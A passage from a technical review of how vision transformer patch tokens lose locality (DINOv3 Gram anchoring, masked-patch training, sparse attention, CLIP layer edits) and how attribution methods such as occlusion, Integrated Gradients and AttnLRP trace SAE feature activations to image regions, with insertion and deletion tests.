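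The comparison with DETR shows that stacking attention layers doesn't automatically cause a loss of detail. DETR starts from a convolutional network and has to output boxes and labels, and either difference could explain why it keeps less detail. For patch maps, findings about one transformer are therefore weak evidence about another with a different task.

### How patch similarity declined while training DINOv3

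The DINOv3 paper reports that locality declined within a single model as training went on. In the largest version, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation performance began to fall after about 200,000 training steps and eventually dropped below its early level. A model the size of DINOv2-g showed the same decline, but milder.

At 200,000 training steps, a map of one patch's similarity to the others was smooth and confined to relevant areas. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to that patch. The model had registers and its patch norms stayed stable, so these were not high-norm tokens, and a histogram of norms would not have revealed the problem. Over the same period, the patch tokens became more similar to the [CLS] token, as one would expect if they were absorbing information about the whole image.

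#### Gram anchoring

The remedy was Gram anchoring. A Gram matrix lists the similarity between every pair of patches. If each row of $X$ is a patch token scaled to length 1, the matrix is $XX^\top$. The method compares the Gram matrix of the model in training, $X_S$, with that of a frozen copy from an earlier stage, $X_G$, and penalises the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2.$$

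The subscript $F$ means that one squares every entry of the difference and adds them up.

Suppose the earlier copy represents a wheel patch as (1, 0) and a sky patch as (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If the sky token drifts to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity rises to 0.6. The matrix contains this number twice, so the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. If the two tokens instead become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), both have changed, but the penalty is 0 because their similarity is still 0. The model can therefore keep learning new features without penalty as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

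DINOv3 added the penalty only after a million training steps, and it improved segmentation within the next 10,000. A further version fed images at twice the usual size to the earlier copy of the model, then shrank the resulting grid of tokens, which made the target similarities smoother.

| Version of the largest DINOv3 | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUv2, depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3% | 0.307 |
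| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6% | 0.285 |
| With larger images for the earlier copy | 88.0% | 55.7% | 0.281 |

The copy has to come from early in training. Copies from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps gave worse results because its own similarities had already degraded. When the developers distilled the smaller DINOv3 models from the large one, they saw no such decline and left the penalty out.

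These results are strong evidence that long training can damage patch similarities and that the damage is reversible. They are less direct evidence of where a token's content comes from, because the penalty preserves whatever similarities the earlier copy had, including any that reflect position more than content. Preserving similarities of that kind would fit Cuttano and colleagues' suspicion about DINOv3's position bias.

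The Gram matrix can also show where two versions of a map disagree. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GramLoop*, give each patch $p$ a drift score, the average squared change in its similarities to all $N$ patches:

$$d_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(\hat G_{pq} - G_{pq}\right)^2.$$

They used the score to rerun some of DINOv3's layers while limiting the changes at patches with high drift. The gains were tiny, such as 0.17 points on ADE20K. The score is still useful after applying a remedy for artifact tokens because it shows which patches the remedy affected most, although it cannot show whether the features before or after the remedy are right.

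### What masked-patch training costs

The masked-patch objective, which trains DINOv2 and DINOv3 on hidden patches, might make their tokens more local. Weng and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the objective. They trained models of four sizes, from Small to Huge, for 300 passes through ImageNet. All the models had four registers.

The table shows the change from adding the objective, with numbers in percentage points. DAVIS tests how well objects can be tracked through video by comparing patch tokens for similarity.

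| Measure | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch matching, last layer | −11.8 | −16.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Appearance decoding, last layer | little change | little change | worse on all six groups | worse on all six groups |
| VOC segmentation | +2.9 | +2.3 | +7.7 | +9.1 |
| DAVIS tracking | −0.8 | −6.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

In the two smaller sizes, the tokens contained about as much appearance information as before, but matching a patch with the same place in another crop became much harder. In the Base model, matching accuracy fell from about 42% to 25%. In the two larger sizes, matching improved, but colour, edges and texture became harder to decode from the last layer. The Huge model lost most on edges and fine texture. Some earlier layers of the larger models gained slightly on certain kinds of appearance information, so the loss was mainly at the end of the network.

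Segmentation improved at every size, even where matching got much worse. This makes sense because every part of an object has the same segmentation label. If the tokens for two dogs become nearly identical, a classifier can label both as "dog" more reliably, but a tracker will confuse them. In videos of overlapping dogs, the Base model with the masked-patch objective tended to swap them. Good segmentation scores are therefore weak evidence that a similarity map can distinguish one part of an object from another.

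#### What Gram anchoring recovered

The researchers also added Gram anchoring late in training, starting from two earlier copies. With a copy of the same model, the Base model's matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1%. With a copy trained without the masked-patch objective, it rose to 40.8%, a gain almost as large as the loss the objective had caused.

In the Large model, that second copy made appearance easier to decode but reduced matching accuracy. Weng and colleagues hypothesize that anchoring passes on whichever local property the earlier copy had kept, which is consistent with how the penalty works.

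It is unclear how far these results apply to the released models. ImageNet is far smaller than the training sets of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and the released DINOv2 Small and Base learned by imitating DINOv2-g, so they may not have the matching problem. The smaller and larger models used different regularisation settings, so size may not explain why their results differ, but the comparison within each pair is sound. Each result comes from one training run. Differences of 12 and 17 points are probably too large to be noise, but the gains of 3 and 4 points for the larger models are less certain.

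### Whether background tokens absorb information about the object

Shi and colleagues propose lazy aggregation as a general explanation for the loss of locality. Most photographs contain more background than object, and the training signal usually applies to the whole image. Attention lets information about the object spread to background tokens, where the [CLS] token can then collect it. They see high-norm tokens as only a symptom of this process.

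Their main measure, the Point-in-Box score tabulated earlier, is how often the patch token most similar to [CLS] lies inside the box around the main object. Registers did not raise the score (41.5% with them, 42.7% without), which counts against high-norm tokens as the cause.

To test the role of attention, they trained a Small model in which some or all layers could only attend within small windows of neighbouring patches:

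| Layers restricted to windows | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1% |
| Four of the layers | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8% |

The score rises as long-range attention is removed, which the explanation predicts. But removing it everywhere also lowers accuracy by 8.4 points, so the model's [CLS] token may contain different information. The version with four restricted layers avoids most of this problem, but its score rises by only two points.

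They also enlarged the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.52. This is weaker support, because with fewer background tokens even a randomly chosen patch would land on the object more often, which could account for much of the gain.

#### What the score leaves out

Point-in-Box checks only the highest-scoring patch in each image. Suppose 60 of 256 patches show the object and score 0.70, one background patch scores 0.71, and the other 195 score 0.20. The image counts as a failure, although the map outlines the object almost perfectly. A fairer measure is how often an object patch scores higher than a background patch, across all such pairs. In this example, it does in 195 of every 196 pairs, or 99.5%.

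The problem extends beyond one patch in at least one real model, the label-trained Base model. When Shi and colleagues plotted all the scores, most of the high-scoring patches were background. Both measures are still worth computing before concluding from the brightest cell that the whole map is wrong.

Similarity to [CLS] is also ambiguous. A background token may resemble [CLS] because it has absorbed information about the object, or because [CLS] contains information about the background. The second possibility is realistic, since Ghiasi and colleagues found that vision transformers classify images better than convolutional networks when only the background is visible.

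The masking experiment described earlier favours absorption, because the model didn't need the pixels of the high-scoring patches even though their tokens resembled the model's summary. A more direct test would replace the object, keep the background pixels the same, and measure how much the background tokens change.

Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, checked whether patch tokens are more useful when their Point-in-Box score is high. In a Small DINO model, the early layers had higher scores than the deep ones throughout training, yet they were much worse for segmentation. Early tokens may describe their own patches well, but they don't contain enough information about what the object is. The layer with the highest score is therefore not necessarily the best one for a map.

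#### Making attention more selective

Su accepts the general diagnosis but argues that tokens need some information from the rest of the image. His remedy keeps long-range attention and changes how the network turns scores into weights. The usual softmax function gives every token some weight, however small. The replacement, entmax-1.5, can give a weight of exactly zero:

$$A_i = \left[\frac{s_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2,$$

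where $s_i$ is the score for token $i$, the brackets turn negative numbers into 0, and $\tau$ is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Over hundreds of background patches, many small weights can add up to a large contribution, which this function can remove.

Su trained four versions of the Small DINO model for 200 passes through ImageNet:

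| Version | ImageNet accuracy | VOC, mIoU | ADE20K, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.50% | 42.80% | 19.85% |
| Four registers | 70.03% | 44.34% | 19.52% |
| Separate processing for [CLS] and patches | 70.04% | 46.22% | 20.51% |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78% | 21.97% |

Sparse attention improved segmentation on VOC by six points without reducing ImageNet accuracy. Registers helped on VOC but not on ADE20K. These results fit the view that unselective mixing harms patch tokens and that registers solve only part of the problem. However, they come from one small model and one run of each version, and better segmentation may not mean that tokens depend more on their own patches.

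Together, the experiments make it likely that background tokens absorb some information about objects. They don't establish how much these tokens absorb in any particular released model, or that [CLS] relies mainly on this information.

### Choosing a layer for the map

No single depth is best for every map. For a classifier trained on labels, the second-to-last layer is a better starting point than the last, where the patch tokens may all contain the image's category. For features of colour or texture in a large self-supervised model, the middle layers are worth trying, since Weng and colleagues found that appearance information is lost mainly at the end of the network. For maps of object categories, using too early a layer makes the map worse overall, as Su's segmentation results show.

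The matching test is a practical way to compare layers in a new model, because it needs no labels and no training:

1. Take a few hundred photographs similar to those that the maps will show, and cut one or more random crops from each.
2. Run the crops and the full images through the model, and record the patch tokens at four or more depths.
3. For each depth, compute the share of crop tokens whose best match lies inside the correct area, and compare it with the share of the image that the crop covers.
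4. Repeat with the linear appearance decoder if the map is about colour or texture.

Tokens from different layers need the preprocessing described earlier. If an intermediate layer beats the last one by only a point or two, the last layer is still a reasonable choice, because its results are the easiest to compare with other people's.

An SAE makes choosing a layer harder because it works only on the layer it was trained on. One has to pick the layer before training or downloading the SAE, and can't move the features to another layer if the maps are noisy. As a rough check, one can map the same concept in a neighbouring layer using similarity to an anchor. If the bright area moves from the object to the background between the two layers, attention has probably moved the information, and the caption should name the layer.

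### Altering the last attention layer in CLIP

As with the classifiers above, CLIP's training does not control what the patch tokens collect in the last layer, so they may pick up information from irrelevant parts of the image. This matters for text maps, which are made by comparing those last-layer tokens with a text.

Several methods change this layer in the trained model and leave all the weights alone. Shi and colleagues list SCLIP, ProxyCLIP and CLIP Surgery among them. The simplest change is to let each patch token attend only to itself, so that the head's output for patch $i$ is its own value vector $v_i$. This is the reason for recording the values, as suggested earlier for text maps. Another option compares queries with queries instead of queries with keys:

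$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot q_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot q_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}.$$

Patches with similar queries, which often show similar content, then exchange information. Suppose an image has two wheel patches with the query (2, 0) and one sky patch with the query (0, 2). With $D_h = 2$, each wheel patch gives 97% of its attention to the two wheel patches and 3% to the sky patch. With the original keys, all three patches might have given most of their attention to the sky patch, so their outputs would have been nearly the same.

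Unaltered CLIP does badly on some of these tests, so the potential gain is large. Shi and colleagues labelled the patches of VOC images by their similarity to the class names and measured an mIoU of 49.0% for a Base-size CLIP, but only 17.1% for a Large one. The Large model classifies images better, so its low score probably reflects a mismatch between patch tokens and text more than a failure to recognise the objects.

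They address the mismatch during training, by changing how the model combines patch tokens into the summary. Their method picks, for each channel, the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter, and averages only those. This raised the scores to 75.0% and 72.4%. In a separate comparison, they trained a Base-size OpenCLIP with several ways of combining the patches:

| How the summary combines patch tokens | ImageNet accuracy | VOC, mIoU |
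|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7% |
| Average of all patches | 55.3% | 13.5% |
| Highest value in each channel | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| Average of the selected half | 56.2% | 75.9% |

Simply taking the highest value in each channel produces most of the improvement. The way a model forms its summary can evidently determine whether its patch tokens match text at all, even when it hardly affects classification. These figures come from retrained models, so they don't predict how much an altered attention layer will help an existing CLIP. Measuring that requires comparing the original and altered versions on labelled images.

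Altering a layer also changes what the map can explain. The patch tokens now contain vectors that the original model never computed, although the [CLS] token, and therefore the classification, can stay exactly the same. The altered tokens are fine for locating a wheel, but explaining why CLIP matched the picture with a caption about wheels requires the unaltered tokens, even if their map is worse. ProxyCLIP requires the same caution as PixelUp because it takes the attention pattern from a second vision model.

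## How to trace a patch activation to the image regions that caused it

Even when a token still describes its own patch, other patches may have activated one of its features. Finding the pixels responsible takes a separate calculation, called attribution, with four steps:

1. Choose one feature in one image, and one token where it is active, usually the token with the highest activation.
2. Treat that activation as the output to explain, just as one might explain a classifier's score for "dog".
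3. Use an attribution method to score every input patch by how much it contributed to the activation.
4. Put the scores on the grid and compare the result with the activation map.

Han and colleagues call the map from step 4 the feature's effective receptive field. If $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ is the contribution of patch $p$ to the activation $z_k$ in image $I$, the map is

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}.$$

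In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every token from the first layer on. The effective receptive field is an estimate of the image area that actually influenced one activation.

One simple way to compare the two maps is to compute how much of the positive attribution falls on the chosen token's own patch and its eight neighbours. If nearly all of it does, the activation map also shows what caused this particular activation. The procedure doesn't work for a feature with an activation of 0, because ReLU is flat there, so gradient-based methods return 0 for every patch. To find out why a feature stayed inactive, one can explain its value before ReLU.

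### A sky token that a wheel activates

Consider an image with two patches, one of sky and one of a wheel, and a network with a single attention layer. Along the direction of some feature, the sky patch supplies a value of 1 and the wheel patch a value of 5. The token over the sky gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the wheel. The token over the wheel gives 90% to the sky and 10% to itself. The residual stream adds nothing in this direction, and the feature subtracts a threshold of 1:

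$$f_{\text{sky}} = \text{ReLU}(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5 - 1) = 3.2, \qquad f_{\text{wheel}} = \text{ReLU}(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 - 1) = 0.4.$$

The activation map is eight times brighter on the sky than on the wheel. But 4.0 of the 4.2 units that reached the sky token before the threshold came from the wheel. A good attribution method should therefore score the wheel much higher than the sky.

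### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover one patch at a time and measure how far the activation falls:

$$\text{Occ}_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}),$$

where $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image without patch $p$. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use this as their reference, because the result depends only on what the network computes and not on how someone wrote the computation down.

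Suppose a covered patch supplies a value of 0 and the attention weights stay the same. Covering the sky lowers the activation from 3.2 to 3.0, so the sky scores 0.2. Covering the wheel lowers it to 0, so the wheel scores 3.2.

An image of 256 patches takes 257 runs of the network, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as too computationally demanding for large models. The computation is easier to justify for patch maps, because each run gives the new activation of every feature at every token. The same 257 runs therefore cover every feature in an SAE dictionary, whereas the methods below need a new calculation for each activation.

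Occlusion fails when patches duplicate one another. If a photograph shows two wheels and either would activate the feature fully, covering only one leaves the activation unchanged, so both score 0. Covering larger blocks, or both wheels together, shows that the feature depends on them.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how much the activation would change if a patch changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every patch. In the example, the gradient is 0.2 for the sky patch and 0.8 for the wheel patch. As long as the feature is active, these values don't depend on what the two patches contain.

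Multiplying each gradient by its input takes the content into account:

$$\text{score}_p = x_p \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}.$$

This gives 0.2 and 4.0. The difference between sensitivity and contribution is large in practice too. *From Activation to Intervention* looked for the patch features that influence a feature of the [CLS] token in DINOv3. Of the 128 features with the highest sensitivity, 96.0% were inactive in the relevant part of the image.

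Gradients also tend to be noisy in deep networks, and Achtibat and colleagues found the noise especially visible in vision transformers. A gradient describes the network's behavior only very close to one input, where a deep network's output can change erratically.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real one:

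$$\text{IG}_p = (x_p - x'_p) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_p}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_p \text{IG}_p = f(x) - f(x').$$

The equation on the right, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the difference in activation between the two images. In the example, the path starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 5). The feature stays at 0 for the first 1/4.2, or 24%, of the path. The gradients then apply for the remaining 76%, which gives scores of 0.15 for the sky and 3.05 for the wheel, adding up to the full activation of 3.2.

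Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced steps, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes. With 50 steps, the method requires 50 forward and backward passes.

The baseline is a serious weakness. People often use a black image, but then $x_p - x'_p = 0$ for every black pixel, so those pixels always score 0. If the wheel's black tyre activated the feature, the map can't show it. A blurred copy of the photograph or an image of its average colour avoids this problem but creates others. For example, a uniform area hardly differs from its blurred version, so it scores close to 0. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) describes a version with random baselines, in which the scores add up to the difference between the image's output and the average baseline output. Making the map with two or three baselines quickly shows how much it depends on the choice.

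### Attention rollout

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, starting from the identity matrix:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\, \tilde A^{(\ell-1)}.$$

Row $i$ of the rollout matrix estimates how much each patch contributed to token $i$. Rollout needs one forward pass and no gradients, but it leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. It also gives every feature at a token the same map, so it can't show why one feature is active there and another isn't.

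In the example, rollout gives 0.2 to the sky and 0.8 to the wheel. A common version averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. This version wrongly ranks the sky above the wheel, at 0.6 to 0.4, because the averaging attributes half of the feature to the residual connection, which carries none of it here. Achtibat and colleagues also report that rollout maps of vision transformers have checkerboard patterns.

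### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the activation and divides it among the inputs of the last operation, then among the inputs of the operation before that, until it reaches the image. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

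$R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what constant terms absorb.

Attention needs further rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP, the method from Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance to each. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores $Z_j$ that the softmax received:

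$$R_{Z_j} = Z_j\left(R_{A_j} - A_j \sum_m R_{A_m}\right),$$

and then divides it equally between the query and the key.

In the example, the attention output of 4.2 receives a relevance of 4.2, and the threshold receives −1. Half of the 4.2 goes to the values, with 0.1 for the sky and 2.0 for the wheel. The other half goes to their attention weights in the same amounts. Softmax scores of 0 and 1.39 produce weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the wheel's score receives 1.39 × (2.0 − 0.8 × 2.1), or 0.44, and the sky's receives 0. The 0.44 is split equally between the sky token's query and the wheel's key. In total, the sky receives 0.32 and the wheel 2.22, and the softmax absorbs the rest.

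The sky's score is higher than under occlusion because its query helped direct attention to the wheel. A simpler variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives 0.2 and 4.0.

| Method | Sky | Wheel | Cost for 256 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map, for comparison | 3.2 | 0.4 | one forward pass |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 3.2 | 257 forward passes, shared by all features |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.8 | one forward and one backward pass |
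| Input × gradient | 0.2 | 4.0 | the same |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 3.05 | about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Rollout | 0.2 | 0.8 | one forward pass |
| Rollout with identity matrix | 0.6 | 0.4 | one forward pass |
| AttnLRP | 0.32 | 2.22 | one forward and one slightly slower backward pass |

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so the method takes little compute. LXT, a software library from the method's developers, implements the rules. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use a variant of the linear rule that gives positive contributions more weight, which reduces the noise.

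In a model with position embeddings, some relevance goes to those embeddings instead of the image patches. The starting vectors of [CLS] and any registers can also receive some. A feature whose relevance goes mainly to a position embedding depends more on where the patch is than on what the picture shows, so the share of relevance that reached the image patches is worth reporting.

#### When the order of multiplication changes the answer

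You et al. found a flaw in the equal-split rule. Its scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies numbers, even when the function is the same. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the rule gives 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. Occlusion gives 24 to all three numbers in both cases.

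A test on two small attention networks without a softmax confirmed the effect. The networks computed identical outputs but performed the operations in a different order, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores because it uses only the function's gradients, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with occlusion scores.

They also tested BERT, a language model, comparing each word's attribution score with the effect of removing that word. For short film-review texts, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, AttnLRP and CP-LRP were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers.

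These results come from text, so they don't show which method is best for images. They are still a good reason to run occlusion on the few regions an AttnLRP map marks most strongly, which takes only a few extra passes.

### Features that are active away from their cause

Han and colleagues applied the procedure to an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model, which has 24 layers. They trained a separate SAE on each layer, using 500 million ImageNet patches per SAE, and used AttnLRP to trace feature activations back through the SAE encoder and the transformer.

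Han and colleagues' main example is a feature they call "Despair". In one photograph it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution map marked a heap of spilled pills some distance away. Someone who looked only at the activation map would conclude that the feature responds to floors, or to nothing in particular. They say the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. An attribution map can't show that both are necessary; testing that requires photographs of pills without a face and of faces without pills.

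This family of models tends to have high-norm tokens on plain floor, so the norm of the "Despair" token would be worth checking.

The researchers inspected the first 100 features of each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the attribution map. They found few before layer 9, all of them active only at the [CLS] token, which has no corresponding image patch. The share then rose sharply, peaking at about 14% in layer 22. Many of these features represented abstract or composite ideas, such as "knight in armour".

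The 14% share at layer 22 comes from only 100 features, so the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. These were the first 100 features, which may differ from the rest. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which generally train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct tokens on its own, so low-numbered features tend to be broader. The researchers acknowledge that the labelling was subjective. It also relied on AttnLRP to show the cause.

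The result still helps to decide when attribution is worth the effort. At layer 22, roughly six in seven features were active in the image regions that caused them, so an activation map at that layer is usually a fair guide to the cause. But you can't tell from the map which features are the exceptions.

### What "attributional evidence" means

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) extended this work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. The 2025 study described the marked patches as those that "causally drive" a feature, but Kim, Han and Kwak call them "attributional evidence" and say they do not claim "formal causal identification" for the framework.

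The new wording is more accurate because AttnLRP never changes the image. It divides up one activation from one run according to a set of rules, and different rules divide it differently, as the two-patch example shows. "AttnLRP assigns most of the activation to the pills" describes the result of that calculation. Saying "the pills caused the activation" would mean that the activation will fall if someone removes the pills, which AttnLRP doesn't test.

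A simple way to test the prediction on a single photograph is to replace the pills with a realistic stretch of floor, rerun the network, and record the activation at the same token and its highest value anywhere in the image. For comparison, one can replace an area of the same size elsewhere. If only the first edit lowers the activation, the causal claim holds for that edit in that photograph.

The follow-up adds examples of puzzling features that attribution helps explain. One layer-22 feature was active at seemingly arbitrary places. Its attribution maps marked three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim and colleagues named it "Three". A [CLS] feature they call "Green Image" had no active patch to look at, but attribution marked the green areas of the scene.

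Kim and colleagues score each patch by the length of its relevance vector, which makes every score positive. The resulting map therefore doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the activation. Summing the relevance values within each patch keeps the sign, so it works better when evidence against the feature matters.

### The insertion test

Both studies checked their maps with an insertion test, which measures how quickly the highest-ranked patches restore an activation:

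1. Record the activation in the complete image.
2. Rank the patches by attribution score, highest first.
3. Start with a blank image and record the activation at the same token.
4. Insert the next few patches in their original places, rerun the network, and record the activation again.
5. Continue until the image is complete.
6. Divide every value by the original activation and calculate the area under the curve.

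Suppose the original activation is 8.0 and each step inserts a fifth of the patches:

| Ranking | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attribution | 0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.79 |
| By activation | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 0.47 |

For the top row, the values after division are 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1, and the area is

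$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{0}{2} + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.95 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.79.$$

The top fifth of patches ranked by attribution restores 60% of the activation, but the top fifth ranked by activation restores only 10%. In this example, the patches where the feature is most active restore less of the activation than randomly chosen patches would.

Han and colleagues found that ranking patches by attribution restored SAE features much faster than ranking them by activation. Ranking by attribution helped a little even for features that were active in the right place. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they tried, ahead of Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which covers many random combinations of patches. Kim and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients came close to AttnLRP.

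#### What can go wrong

An image with a few patches on a blank background is unlike anything in the training data. The inserted patches have sharp borders that aren't in the photograph, and a feature for corners or grids may respond to them. The network may also distribute its attention differently when most patches are identical. A low activation halfway through the test could therefore mean that the ranking is poor or that the network doesn't process such an unfamiliar image normally.

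The background colour also affects the insertion test. A feature for overcast sky may already be active on a grey image, which leaves little activation for the inserted patches to restore. A ranking made by occluding patches with grey also has an unfair advantage when the insertion test uses a grey background, because both use the same replacement. Repeating the test on a blurred copy of the photograph shows whether the order of the methods depends on the background.

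Curves can rise above 1, as Kim and colleagues saw in a related test on a convolutional network. They inserted internal concepts from one layer and measured a concept in a later one. Inserting only the concepts with positive scores produced a stronger response than inserting all of them, because the others reduced it. Integrated Gradients did best in that test, so AttnLRP's lead for SAE features doesn't extend to every use.

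#### Deletion and other controls

Deletion reverses the test by starting with the complete image and blanking patches, highest score first. A good ranking makes the activation fall quickly, which gives a small area under the activation curve. Insertion tests whether the marked patches are sufficient to activate the feature, while deletion tests whether they are necessary. If an image contains two wheels and either can activate the feature, inserting one restores the activation, but deleting one has no effect.

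The choice of test can change which method looks best. You and colleagues also removed words from the short film-review texts in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in another. AttnLRP separated the curves from the two runs slightly better than CP-LRP did (0.83 against 0.79), although its relevance scores agreed far less than CP-LRP's with the effect of removing single words.

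An area of 0.79 means little without a comparison. The basic control is the average curve of 20 or more random rankings. A stricter control inserts patches from the centre outwards. The main object is usually in the middle, so even a useless method would beat a random ranking if it favoured the centre.

If the activation sits in a high-norm artifact token, attribution may find the right cause even though the token's location on the activation map means nothing. Replacing the pixels under that token with another piece of the same background tests whether the location matters. If the activation doesn't change, the token's own patch didn't supply it. Adding a test-time register is a stronger test because it moves the high-norm token out of the image. If the activation moves to the register and attribution still marks the pills, the network was only using the floor token to store the information.

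### Why overlap with the object proves little

Many studies score attribution maps by how well they match an outline of the object drawn by a person. This measures plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to people. It doesn't establish faithfulness, which is whether the map reflects what the network used, because a map can have either property without the other.

If a "boat" feature depends on water, a faithful map marks the water and overlaps poorly with the boat. A program that traces the boat would get a perfect overlap score without using the network.

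Kim and colleagues measured both properties for a convolutional classifier, VGG16, on 752 images with object masks. The highest point of the Integrated Gradients map fell on the object in 86.9% of images, compared with 79.3% for plain gradients. But Integrated Gradients did worse on fidelity, which measures how well a map predicts changes in the output when parts of the image change. It scored −0.017, compared with 0.093 for plain gradients. Other methods did well on both measures, so good overlap can accompany good fidelity, but it can't replace an insertion or deletion test.

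Overlap can also fail to distinguish good explanations of a feature from poor ones. *From Activation to Intervention* gave a language model four kinds of evidence about bird features in DINOv3, ranging from the most active images alone to a full set that also included inactive images and edited reconstructions. The model then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Its accuracy rose from 63.4% with the least evidence to 72.9% with the most, but the overlap score for its text descriptions and the active regions stayed between 0.23 and 0.25.

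### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

*From Activation to Intervention* works in the opposite direction to attribution, from an edited feature to a picture. For a patch token $h_p$ in which feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ and decoder direction $w_k$, the edit is

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves the token unchanged, and 2 doubles the feature. The formula changes the original token rather than the SAE's reconstruction of it, so the SAE's errors elsewhere don't affect the result. The edit applies only to the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. The edited tokens pass through the last layer, and a separately trained decoder generates an image from them.

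Strengthening a feature and observing how the image changes can separate properties that occur together in photographs. The images that most activated one DINOv3 feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also in flight with their tails spread. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter and did not change the pose, which suggests that the feature responds to colour.

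Across four datasets and two vision models, adding such reconstructions to the most and least active images improved the language model's predictions in seven of eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding the least active images to the most active ones had helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. This supports the earlier advice to test a feature's name on images where it is inactive, which are very easy to collect.

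#### What the picture can and cannot establish

Like other interventions, the reconstruction is evidence about what the feature represents, but not about which pixels activated it. For example, strengthening the "Despair" feature in the floor patches would not show whether the pills helped activate it.

The decoder learned to draw natural images, so if white tails usually come with some other trait, it may draw that trait too. One can check for this by feeding the new picture back into the vision model and measuring the feature again. For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of edits, compared with about 50% by chance, and rose steadily with the strength of the edit in 63.1% of cases. A picture may therefore look convincing without containing more of the feature as the vision model measures it.

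Features of the [CLS] token did better, at 87.0%. The decoder can't use [CLS], so the method finds patch features that influence the target [CLS] feature and edits them together. Editing the top-ranked patch features changed the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for a control set of randomly chosen active features. The edits to the top-ranked features were about four times larger, but their effect was still roughly ten times as great relative to the size of the edit.

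Strong edits can fail completely. When the researchers moved the patch tokens straight along the gradient, the target rose by 342.5 inside the network. After they drew the image and fed it back in, the target had fallen by 18.5 and the picture had visibly broken down. An edit of the same size along the directions of 256 selected features raised the target by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after the image was fed back in. Small edits checked this way are much more trustworthy than dramatic pictures.

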